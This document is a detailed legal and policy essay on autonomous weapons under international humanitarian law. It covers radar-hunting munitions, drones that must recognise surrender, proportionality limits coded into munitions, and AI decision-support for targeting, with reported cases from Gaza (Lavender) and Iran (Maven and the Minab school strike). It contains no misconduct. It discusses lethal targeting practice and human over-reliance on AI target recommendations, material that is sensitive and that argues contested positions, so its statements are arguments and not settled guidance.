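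Militaries have their own reason to group strikes together, because destroying one radar may bring little military advantage while blinding an entire air-defence network may bring a great deal. Ten states, including Germany and the United Kingdom, have declared that advantage must be assessed for an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for radar hunters that take part in a coordinated operation against an air-defence system, but insists that the attack as a whole be a finite event with defined limits. The American view that a single firing may be only part of an attack leaves more room to group strikes. Without some limit, a government could call an entire campaign one attack, and almost any strike in it would then seem worth the civilian harm.

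States also disagree about how early a person may make the judgement. The United States and the United Kingdom, as noted earlier, would allow a long interval in some circumstances. According to Bruun and colleagues, some states also argue that a person need not always stay in control until the warhead reaches the target. Germany holds that it can be enough for users to have "sufficient assurance" that the system will act foreseeably and lawfully once activated. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019) recorded the opposing view that a human judgement must be close in time to an attack to be meaningful.

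The number of hours matters less than what can change during them. An air-defence radar will still be military at the end of the afternoon, but if it is mounted on a lorry, it may stand on a bare hill at noon and beside a school at two o'clock. A munition that only detects radar pulses will not detect the school. Those who favour early judgement are right that a specialist who approves the signal library a year ahead can settle much of the question of what the radar is. But the specialist cannot settle what will be around it, which requires someone with recent information about the area.

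The designers' safeguards cannot replace that information either. Workshop participants generally accepted that the duty to take feasible precautions in an attack does not, on its face, apply to a weapon's development. A self-destruct timer may be a good reason to choose one munition over another, but the officer still has to decide whether to launch it today. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that if she changes the target profile during the flight, she may be starting a new attack that needs a new assessment.

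Both readings would allow the officer to use the radar hunter for a short time over a sector whose transmitters she knows. Over a sector she does not know, the readings could differ in the same way as for the unfamiliar town district discussed earlier.

### One radar or any radar

Article 51(4) requires attackers to direct an attack at "a specific military objective". According to Bruun and colleagues, lawyers have traditionally taken this to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified. The officer in this example has not identified any radar.

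Experts at the workshop disagreed about whether a class of targets can count as specific. Some thought it could, so that a weapon programmed to attack tanks could strike any tank it found. The United States takes a similar view in its 2020 commentary, which allows a commander to make "potential targets" the object of an attack. Other experts pointed to Article 51(5)(a), which forbids bombarding several separate objectives in a town as if they were one. They thought the same principle might rule out a weapon programmed to attack several distinct targets on one mission.

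That argument is weaker than it seems. Article 51(5)(a) protects the civilians and civilian objects between military objectives. Bombers that flatten a district because it contains three barracks also kill the people who live between the barracks, but a munition that dives at a single radar leaves the rest of the district standing. A strict rule that each attack must target one identified object would also make anti-vehicle mines unlawful, which states have chosen to restrict rather than ban.

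A class of targets should therefore be acceptable if it is narrow enough. The experts agreed that a specific objective is narrower than a "goal" or a "mission", and "enemy equipment" would be almost as broad as those. A reasonable test is whether everything in the class that the weapon might find where and when it operates would be a lawful target. A model of radar might pass this test in one sector but fail it in the next because a civil airport there has bought the same model.

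The ICRC's simpler proposal would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature. Most workshop participants also thought such targets raise fewer problems than objects that become military through their use, purpose or location. A hotel becomes a military objective when troops move in, and a bridge may become one because a column is about to cross it. Software can easily recognise a bridge, but it cannot detect a commander's plan to cross it. The ICRC adds that armies may not classify objects of this second kind as targets wholesale or in advance, because they must keep checking whether the classification still holds.

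One participant objected that the relevant test is whether engineers can translate a target into technical indicators. A fishing boat from which soldiers are firing rockets is military only by use, but a sensor that detects the launches might identify it very reliably. "Military by nature" can also cover objects that are not lawful targets. A burnt-out tank fits the description, but Article 52 also requires that an object's destruction offer a definite military advantage at the time, and destroying the tank offers none. The category is an imperfect guide, but an officer can apply it before launching a weapon, and investigators can check afterwards whether she did.

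### A soldier in front of a drone

A small drone with a thermal camera patrols a line of trenches. Its target profile describes a warm, human-sized shape, perhaps carrying a rifle, inside an area where the user expects only enemy soldiers. The user knows the area, the time and roughly how many soldiers are there, but not which soldier the drone will select or what that soldier will be doing then.

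At dusk, a soldier climbs out of the trench, drops his rifle and lifts his arms.

Attackers must spare a soldier who is hors de combat. Brehm (2019) notes in *Targeting people* that a surrendering soldier gains this protection once he has clearly expressed his intention to surrender. Under Article 41 of the Protocol, people who are hors de combat keep their protection only if they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The article protects anyone who is recognised as hors de combat or who, in the circumstances, "should be recognized" as such. It does not specify who or what must recognise them.

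The ICRC doubts that a drone could recognise when a soldier is surrendering or wounded. Soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. States disagree even about the white flag, which France and Belgium, among others, treat as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as an offer to talk. A soldier laying down his rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. Wounded soldiers may lie still, wave incoherently, or move towards the enemy's lines in search of a doctor, which software could mistake for an advance. A soldier's status can also change within seconds, long after the user activated the drone. The ICRC therefore finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using such weapons against people would not create a significant risk of violations.

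It cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), on the recognition of surrender, to support the point that a weapon working from a generalised profile cannot reliably interpret context or ambiguous gestures. The difficulty lies more in understanding a gesture than in detecting it. A soldier who surrenders makes a gesture he expects the enemy to understand, but its meaning depends on the circumstances. Raised arms mean something different when the soldier has dropped his rifle than when he is holding a grenade. Two armies that have fought each other for a year may also have developed signals that no engineer has heard of.

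A similar problem arises with civilians, who lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Whether an act counts as direct participation can depend on its purpose. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he means to sell them for profit, he remains protected. If he means to help the other side, attackers may target him during the theft. The theft would look the same on camera in both cases. A soldier watching the screen might not know which it was, but he could ask what else his unit knew about the man, or wait.

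### Why not treat the drone like artillery?

Defenders of such drones can reply that a shell cannot accept a surrender either. Gunners lawfully shell trenches where someone may be about to surrender.

Under Article 41, whether an attacker should recognise a surrender depends on "the circumstances". A gun crew 20 kilometres away cannot see the soldier's hands, so nobody could expect them to recognise his surrender. The drone, however, is ten metres away with its camera pointed at him. A pilot watching the picture would have to hold fire, and it would be strange if an army could escape that duty by removing the pilot and keeping the camera. But this does not by itself show that the observer has to be human. If software recognised the surrender and called off the strike, the soldier would have the protection he is due under Article 41.

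IHL also forbids denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC argues that an army using drones that cannot recognise surrender or incapacity may violate this rule, depending on how it uses them. It is most concerned about swarms and other large-scale uses, in which several drones might strike soldiers who were already hors de combat.

The danger grows as the fight goes on. Suppose 40 soldiers attack across a field and a swarm of drones stops them. Ten minutes later, 10 are dead, 18 are too badly wounded to fight and the rest have run back. At the start, everyone in the field who matched the target profile was a lawful target. Now the only people alive there are the wounded, who are protected but still match the profile because their bodies are warm. Keeping civilians out of the area would not help them, so the limits that make a radar hunter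 acceptable are much less effective for a drone that attacks people. A commander could stop the drones after two minutes, but soldiers would already be lying wounded by then.

### Coding doubt

Engineers could program the drone to hold fire whenever it is unsure. Most or all of the experts at the Stockholm workshop would accept such programming as a fail-safe, but not as a replacement for a person's evaluation.

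They had good reason to be cautious, because a machine's confidence score may not address the question a lawyer has doubts about. Recognition software typically scores how well an image matches a category. It might correctly identify a man as a soldier in enemy uniform with 98 per cent confidence, when the doubt is about whether he has surrendered. If engineers never trained the system to recognise surrender, its score will not reflect that doubt.

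The presumption of civilian status does not help him either, because he is not a civilian. He depends on the attacker's duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not protected. Bruun and colleagues cite a 1987 commentary on the Protocol, under which a commander with even slight doubt about a target must seek more information. A drone can do some of this by circling again or moving closer. But its battery may last only a few more minutes, so an engineer has to decide beforehand what it should do if doubt remains when the battery is about to run out. A strict reading of the duty would require it to crash harmlessly in a field rather than attack.

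Programming doubt into a drone is still worthwhile as a fail-safe, because a drone that spares most surrendering soldiers is better than one that spares none. But a commander who knows about the safeguard may launch the drone where he would otherwise have hesitated.

### Would better sensors solve the problem?

Some states and experts at the workshop acknowledged that the case against such weapons rests on the limits of present recognition technology, and that machines may one day match or surpass people at recognising surrender. This is plausible, since frightened young soldiers also miss some surrenders and software has improved greatly since Sparrow's article appeared in 2015. Current AI models can label the objects in a picture and also describe what is happening in it.

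Sharper pictures would solve only part of the problem. In Ukraine, soldiers have surrendered to remotely piloted drones by gesturing at the camera, and the pilots have then guided them towards captivity. The cameras were good enough, but the surrenders also depended on someone understanding the gesture, waiting to see what the soldier did next and showing him where to go. An autonomous drone would need software that could do the same on a computer small enough to carry, because the enemy may have jammed its link to a larger one.

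There is little evidence about how well software does this in combat. The drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026 had a much easier target, a propane tank, which keeps its shape and has no intentions, and it still hit a building on the way. That was a failure of navigation more than of recognition, but it illustrates the ICRC's warning that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Combat involves hacking, deception and countermeasures, and the systems of two armies may interact in untested ways.

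Deception is a particular problem with surrender. If soldiers learn that drones spare anyone who raises his arms, some will raise their arms until the drone has passed and then pick up their rifles, even though pretending to surrender in order to kill an enemy violates IHL. Engineers would then come under pressure to make the software accept fewer surrenders, which would endanger soldiers who really wanted to give up. Human soldiers are also tempted to distrust surrenders, but each can judge the man in front of him, whereas a software update changes how every drone in the army behaves.

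Testers could learn a good deal about such a drone before anyone used it. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one surrender in a hundred, they would need about 300 staged surrenders without a failure. The tests would have to include smoke, darkness, torn uniforms, people with one arm, and people crawling or in shock. Experienced drone pilots should be given the same scenes, because the effects-based reading needs a comparison between the drone and humans. Volunteers on a training ground would still behave differently from men who thought they were about to die, so the results would support only a cautious first use.

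On present evidence, the effects-based reading leads to almost the same conclusion as the ICRC's. An army cannot lawfully release this drone over the trenches if it has no good reason to believe that the drone will spare people who surrender or lie wounded. If the tests went well, that conclusion would change, but the human-judgement reading would still require a person to judge whether this soldier was a lawful target, because his status depends on what he is doing at that moment, which no one could have judged at launch. A remote pilot could make that judgement, so the human-judgement reading would not rule out armed drones in general.

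### What the ICRC would ban

The ICRC proposes that states prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly, and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. All other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. There would also be limits on duration, area and the number of strikes, and the requirements described earlier for supervision or self-destruction would apply.

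The ban on attacking people has precedents. The bans on anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers did not outlaw comparable weapons for use against vehicles and equipment. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts weapons that meet several conditions, one of which is that each submunition detects and engages a single target "object". The ICRC bases its legal argument on the risk of violations and leaves the moral objection to machines killing people for separate discussion.

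The line between people and objects can produce strange results, since an autonomous munition could lawfully kill three soldiers inside a tank but not one walking beside it. The distinction makes more sense as a rule about recognition. A working tank in enemy hands is almost always a lawful target, and soldiers who want to surrender can climb out and leave it. But the crew may not have time, and may instead try to surrender by turning the gun backwards or hanging a shirt from the hatch. A munition that detects only the outline of a tank would miss both signals. Surrender therefore remains a problem when the target is a vehicle, although it probably arises less often.

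The ICRC says its limits are based on existing IHL and argues that careful legal reviews should already lead states to adopt many of them. But it acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law requires, and it asks for a treaty to settle the question. A government that accepts the effects-based reading could support the ban in such a treaty. It would only have to conclude that no drone is likely to recognise surrender reliably for some years, and that a ban is easier to agree on before armies depend on such weapons.

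## A casualty estimate made by a machine

An attack with a weapon that strikes only lawful targets can still break the rule of proportionality, because it may harm civilians nearby. To apply the rule, an attacker has to predict how much harm the attack will do to civilians and what military advantage it will bring, then decide whether the harm would be excessive in relation to the advantage. Events can later confirm or refute the predictions, but they cannot show whether ten deaths were too many, because that is a value judgement.

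### What militaries already calculate

Planners have long used software to predict civilian harm, a practice called collateral damage estimation. American planners follow a five-level method set out in a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction. They start by checking the target and looking for homes, hospitals and other civilian buildings within reach of the blast. If there are any, they consider a smaller warhead, a different fuse or another angle of approach. They estimate deaths only if none of these options would keep the buildings safe. For that estimate, they use tables of how many people a type of building usually holds by day and by night.

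Such tables cannot account for someone who happens to drive past. That may matter little when the target is a bunker that planners have watched for a week, but it matters a great deal when a munition could strike anywhere in a valley. A munition with a camera could count the people near the target just before it strikes.

Software may also help estimate indirect harm. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, describes how militaries increasingly use AI tools to assess effects and anticipate harm in cities, where civilian infrastructure is closely interconnected. The ICRC holds that attackers must count any indirect harm they could reasonably foresee, however distant or delayed, so with better models they would have to count more.

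Militaries have no comparable method for predicting advantage. Engineers can calculate whether a bomb will bring down a bridge, but how much its loss will delay an enemy division depends on the enemy's plans and on what the attacker does next. According to the ICRC, the advantage must also be substantial and relatively close, and destroying identical objects can bring different advantages as the war develops. Destroying another bridge, for example, may bring no advantage if the enemy has already crossed the river.

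Collateral damage estimation ends with a predicted number of deaths. A commander then, as the last step, decides whether the target justifies them.

### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge that decision by a standard that comes largely from the Yugoslavia tribunal. In 2000 the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing campaign for the tribunal's prosecutor suggested that civilian harm and military advantage should be weighed as a "reasonable military commander" would weigh them. The tribunal's judges set out a similar test in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the trial of a general whose troops had besieged Sarajevo. They asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

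One incident in the case was the shelling of a football match in the suburb of Dobrinja in June 1993. Soldiers were in the crowd, but the judges held that an attack on about 200 people, including many children, would clearly have been excessive.

Most cases are harder. The 1987 commentary on the Protocol gives commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment", which they should exercise with common sense and in good faith. Bohrer, in *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels*, observes that reasonable commanders often weigh the same facts differently, and that the law uses a flexible standard rather than a rule that would always give the same answer.

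This standard does not by itself require a human decision. Even if software made the choice, a court could ask what a reasonable commander would have expected. But it would have to decide whose information counts. Suppose a munition's camera records ten people beside the target and the officer who launched it never sees the picture. If only her knowledge counts, an army could reduce its legal risk by telling its officers less. If the camera's data counts too, the court would be judging her by something she could not have known. The fairest solution is to ask what she could have foreseen, at launch, about the situations the munition might meet.

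### An average that hides the worst strike

In an example with invented numbers, an officer activates a loitering munition to destroy a rocket launcher that keeps moving around a farming district. She knows from weeks of drone footage what sort of place the launcher will probably be in when the munition finds it.

| Where the munition finds the launcher | Chance | Civilian deaths if it strikes | Contribution to the average |
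|---|---|---|---|
| In an open field | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Beside a farmhouse | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Beside a queue at a bus stop | 10% | 10 | 1.0 |
| All cases together | 100% | | 1.6 |

Suppose she judges that up to three civilian deaths would not be excessive for this launcher. The operation looks acceptable because the average of 1.6 is well below that limit, but one time in ten the munition will dive at a launcher beside a bus queue and kill more than three times as many people as she considers justified. She would call off that strike if she were watching the camera.

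On the ICRC's view, she may not activate the munition as it stands, because every strike she can reasonably foresee must be proportionate by itself. The American position gives her more scope to rely on the average, because the commander assesses the risk to civilians from activating the weapon.

It is reasonable to average over facts that nobody can find out, but much less reasonable to average over facts that will be available before anyone dies. Defenders of the average can point out that ordinary gunnery relies on one too. A shell fired at a launcher on an empty road may hit a bus that comes round the bend while the shell is in the air, and the gunners have to accept this small risk because they cannot find out about the bus in time. The munition's camera, however, will record the queue before the strike.

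If the munition could recognise the queue and hold fire, average deaths would fall from 1.6 to 0.6, and it would still strike the launcher nine times out of ten. An army that could easily add this ability but did not would struggle to show that it had taken all feasible precautions, even if a court accepted an average of 1.6 deaths as proportionate.

As with the radar hunter, repetition makes the worst case likely. Over 20 such missions, the chance of at least one strike on a queue is about 88 per cent, and the army should expect 32 civilian deaths, 20 of them in queues.

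### A limit of three deaths

Suppose that software on the munition estimates civilian deaths before each strike and holds fire if the figure is above three. The munition would strike in the field and beside the farmhouse, but not at the bus stop. The limit has to apply to each strike. A limit on the operation as a whole would change nothing, because 1.6 is already below three.

Its value depends on the quality of the estimate. If the software misses the queue one time in five, perhaps because people are sheltering under a roof, the average rises from 0.6 to 0.8. A limit on expected deaths can also hide the same problem on a smaller scale, because the software would allow a strike with a 25 per cent chance of killing ten people, which has an expected toll of 2.5. Engineers could add a second limit, on the worst plausible result, but someone would have to decide how unlikely a disaster must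 be before it is excluded from the calculation.

When the munition detects the farmhouse, the software compares its estimate of two civilian deaths with the limit of three, which is arithmetic. Someone made the value judgement earlier, by deciding that three deaths would not be excessive. That person might be the officer, who knows that the launcher has been shelling a town. It might also be a general who set one limit for a whole campaign, or an engineer whose default setting nobody changed. The software would make the same comparison in each case, but the engineer would have set the limit on civilian deaths without knowing anything about the war.

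Militaries set such limits before they had autonomous weapons. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting at the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, later said that the defence secretary or the president had to approve any air strike expected to kill 30 or more civilians. A strike expected to kill fewer could still be unlawful. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that policy restrictions limited planners there more than any lack of intelligence or technology did.

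Militaries can also raise their limits on civilian casualties. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites a 2024 Washington Post report that the Israeli military had raised the number of civilian casualties it would accept in Gaza. The newspaper named this among the causes of the high death toll. If software applied the limit, one change to the setting could affect every later strike.

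A limit on deaths also leaves out the duty to take precautions. If the two people at the farmhouse are loading a van and will probably be gone in ten minutes, the attacker should wait, provided the launcher will still be there. Software that checks only whether the toll is below three would strike at once. Engineers could program it to look for safer moments, but they would have to specify how much military risk to accept by waiting.

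### Can "excessive" be a number?

Many lawyers object that nobody can reduce "excessive" to a number, because lives and military advantage have no common unit. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, argues that people should make the decisions in which humanity and military necessity conflict, although machines may gather and combine the information.

The objection is too strong if it means that a commander can never state a figure. An officer who would accept two civilian deaths to destroy a launcher but refuse ten has a limit somewhere between them, even if she has never written it down. Injuries and ruined homes complicate the comparison, but she has to take them into account anyway. She cannot derive the figure from the treaty, so it records her own judgement and cannot replace it.

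Those who would rely on machines reply that a commander may make this judgement in advance. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, point out that even a fully autonomous weapon needs someone to program its parameters and an operator to decide to use it in a particular place. The reply is convincing for a short attack. If the officer sets the limit at two o'clock for a strike that must happen by twenty past, she has weighed the likely deaths against this launcher's importance, as she would before ordering an air strike.

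The reply is weaker when circumstances change. At ten past two, the launcher may fire its last rocket and its crew may run away. Destroying it would then bring little advantage, so even two deaths could be excessive, but the limit would still be three. The staff could prepare a lower figure for an empty launcher and another for the last hour before a ceasefire. But they would have to think of every such change beforehand, and the munition would have to detect it.

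Under English administrative law, an official with discretion may adopt a general policy but must remain willing to consider exceptional cases. A preset limit resembles such a policy, but once a munition with no radio link is activated, nobody can consider an exception that its designers left out. IHL has no explicit rule of this kind, but the ICRC gives a related warning that changes after activation may invalidate the user's assessment.

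A very low limit would reduce the danger, and a limit of zero would remove it, because there is nothing to weigh if no civilian harm is expected. The ICRC's proposal to allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects would have much the same effect. The higher the limit, the more its lawfulness depends on the value of the particular target at that moment, and therefore on how recently someone has considered that value.

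### How officers and scholars judge

*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested human judgement by asking people how many civilian deaths they would accept. The respondents were 289 academics from 11 countries who specialised in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) describe the procedure in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*, a Hebrew report on the same experiment. Each participant read about two planned or completed attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small airbase. Both descriptions ruled out any less harmful way to gain the same advantage. Participants who considered the target legitimate could then answer that the attack was permissible only if it put no civilians at risk, with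 almost any number of civilian deaths, or up to a number of deaths that they filled in. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer. The researchers told them to ignore injuries and damage to buildings.

The academics and officers chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, which suggests that they understood the rule. But those who gave a number disagreed widely.

| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Airbase: median | Airbase: middle half of answers |
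|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | about 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| American public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

If an attack on the headquarters had been likely to kill 150 civilians, more than half of the officers who gave a number would have called it off, and at least a quarter would have gone ahead. The academics' answers differed by 100 deaths even between the 40th and 60th percentiles, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy*.

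Neither the academics' disciplines nor the officers' combat experience explained the disagreement. Nationality explained some of it, because American academics and officers accepted more deaths than their counterparts from other countries and disagreed more among themselves. Statman and colleagues suggested that a group's answers counted as reasonably consistent if the range of the middle half of the answers, divided by the median, was no more than 1. No group met that standard for either target. The non-American academics came closest, with a ratio of 1.15 for the headquarters, while the American officers' ratio for the same target was 5.43.

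Some results were more encouraging. On average, academics and officers accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, as the rule requires, whereas the public hardly distinguished between them. Before asking for a limit, the researchers also asked some participants whether an attack that killed 30 civilians would be permissible. That figure influenced the limits given by academics and the public, but there was no sign that it influenced the officers' limits.

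In an earlier experiment, also summarised by the Israel Democracy Institute, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon asked 331 lawyers and legal academics to assess a plan for a targeted killing. They varied the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm, and both affected the answers in the direction the law would suggest. But the answers also depended on the respondents' politics. The average probability of finding the plan proportionate was 90.9 per cent among "hawks", 78.1 per cent among "centrists" and 52.1 per cent among "doves".

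These experiments probably exaggerate how much commanders would disagree in practice. Readers of a short description of a headquarters have to guess how its loss would affect the enemy. Mordechai Kremnitzer, commenting in the Hebrew report, attributes the spread partly to different guesses about military advantage, and also to the vagueness of the rule and conflicting moral intuitions. A real commander would have a staff, intelligence reports and orders that narrow the choice. Still, the results are strong evidence that training in the rule is not enough to make people apply it the same way.

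### Whether disagreement favours the machine

If people disagree this much, a machine is attractive because it could give the same answer on the same facts, so that a family's safety would not depend on which officer was on duty. This would be an improvement for civilians provided that the answer was a good one, since a program could also be consistent by accepting 500 deaths for every headquarters.

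But testers have no correct figure to check the machine's estimate against. Sulitzeanu-Kenan says in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, "Nobody can actually say what this number should be". Engineers could train software on officers' answers, but they would have to choose between American officers' answers and those of the stricter Israelis, and that choice would be a judgement about how many civilian deaths are acceptable.

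Investigators grading past decisions may judge an attack more harshly if they know it killed many civilians, so their grades would not be a neutral benchmark for comparing software with commanders. In *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, Broude and Levy (2019) designed an experiment to test whether laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience can disregard the outcome, as IHL requires. Anyone making the comparison should hide the outcomes from the graders.

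The lack of a benchmark is a serious problem for the effects-based reading. Under that reading, a machine may normally take over a task once tests show that it performs at least as well as a person, but in close cases no test can show this for the decision about whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman write in the Hebrew report that experts do agree when the harm is very small or very large in relation to the target's value. They suggest that the drafters of the Protocol may have had only such cases in mind. The Rome Statute makes a disproportionate attack a war crime only if the harm is "clearly" excessive. Software could therefore be a useful safeguard against strikes that almost any commander would refuse, and testers could check that it stops them.

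A supporter of the effects-based reading can also use this disagreement to argue that if reasonable commanders may accept anything from 30 to 200 deaths for a headquarters, a machine that accepts 60 stays within the law. This is a good argument about the outcome, but a range that wide makes it more important who chooses within it, because the choice can make a difference of 170 lives. Article 57 gives the decision to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and according to the commentary they should decide in good faith, which software cannot do. An officer who sets the figure for a particular attack can meet both expectations, even if the munition then does the calculation.

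Amichai Cohen, another commentator in the Hebrew report, thinks the search for a number misses the purpose of the rule. In his view, proportionality protects civilians mainly by obliging commanders to gather intelligence, plan to reduce harm, give warnings, weigh the decision and investigate afterwards. He points out that in the few cases where international courts have convicted someone of a disproportionate attack, the attacker had also failed to take precautions. Software could do much of this work if Cohen is right. He even wants the weighing done by whichever part of the military knows most about the attack's effects on civilians, which might be the team with the best software.

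*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, questions whether the proportionality principle can give practical guidance when experts disagree so widely. It suggests approaching the principle through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person who acts. That would make a human decision-maker essential, but the proposal concerns ethics, and the Protocol's test is whether the expected harm would be excessive.

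Kremnitzer offers commanders a more practical check, which is to ask how many civilian casualties on their own side they would accept from an enemy attack that gave the enemy a similar advantage. An officer could do this before setting the munition's limit at three. Her superiors and lawyers could then ask, before the munition takes off, why she chose three rather than one, but only if she has written the limit down.

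## When a person approves targets proposed by a machine

An officer who sets a limit on civilian deaths decides before the software runs. With a decision-support system, the software first proposes a target, and a person then approves or rejects it. If that person approves with hardly any thought, they still decide on every attack but leave nearly all the judgement to the software.

### From sensor data to a list of targets

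The best-documented system is the American military's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, explains how it works. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources, and has since added more. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. On one screen, a user can pick one of these, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result.

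Language models, at first Anthropic's Claude, let users query the data in ordinary English. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that commanders can ask for a list of targets, such as radar stations or senior officers, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

People are involved at several stages. Analysts check the labels on the images, other staff may examine the intelligence behind a target and estimate civilian harm, and a commander approves the strike. Each mostly relies on what the previous person passed on, so an early mistake can look more credible at every stage because more people have accepted it.

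Before Maven, according to its founding director, Drew Cukor, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people performed as well as one of more than 2,000 had during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Savings on that scale could give each officer more time to think, but they could also leave about 20 people to approve what more than 2,000 used to examine.

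### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military was using an AI system called Lavender to choose people to kill in Gaza. His sources, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the system scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Abraham told Democracy Now! that the resulting list had up to 37,000 Palestinians on it.

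According to an article extract in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the machine had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that it was a man. They knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Some of the people it marked had only a loose connection to a militant group, or none.

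Israel's armed forces, the IDF, dispute much of this. The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict who is one. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The IDF (2024) gave a fuller account in a statement that it last updated in October 2026. According to that account, an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after an individual assessment of the expected advantage and civilian harm. The IDF also says that a person's inclusion in Lavender cannot be the only basis for targeting him.

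Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts. The IDF and Abraham's sources directly contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts who is a militant, but their disagreement over how officers reviewed its output is less clear. The IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while Abraham's sources describe what officers did. Both accounts could be accurate if officers ignored the procedures, or if their superiors accepted 20 seconds as an independent examination. Figures on review times and rejected names would help settle this, but neither IDF statement includes any.

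If the reported figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong there. Confirming that a target was male would have caught few of these errors, since a man the system wrongly took for a fighter would still pass. Lack of time is a weak excuse for such a brief check, because fifty officers working eight hours a day could have spent 20 minutes on every name and finished in about a month. A commander might have had to act faster against a man who was about to disappear, but that would not explain why brief checks were the general practice.

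### Maven in the war with Iran

By May 2025 Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users, and NATO allies use it too. Its largest known test began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Central Command confirmed its use of AI tools and that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, citing the Washington Post, says that Maven and Claude suggested and ranked hundreds of targets and supplied their coordinates.

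Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He added that "the final decision is always made by a human" (Harding 2026, *AI at war in Iran*).

Outsiders know little about how accurate the system was. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss its performance with Al-Monitor (2026). According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. At these rates, an analyst who accepted every label would have been less accurate than one who ignored the machine. The software has probably improved a good deal since 2024.

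The best-known error of the war happened on its first day, when missiles hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children; some counts are higher. The American military has not officially accepted responsibility, though Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

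The site had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised in Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), found that satellite images had shown separating walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. One analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But the analyst used a tool that was not linked to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders.

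Maven then recommended the school, among other sites, for attack, according to Bloomberg's sources, who had taken part in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays their account. They said some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that work on target lists, which took hours in earlier wars, had taken minutes. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike.

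Other accounts blame people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that view from former officials and others. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources, who said that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. American forces have also made deadly mistakes that nobody blamed on AI. Lawfare recalls a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians.

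These explanations of Minab are compatible. People failed to update a record, software passed the error on, and other people trusted the result. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October, so how much the software contributed is still uncertain. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision. He is probably right, but that person's approval did not protect the children.

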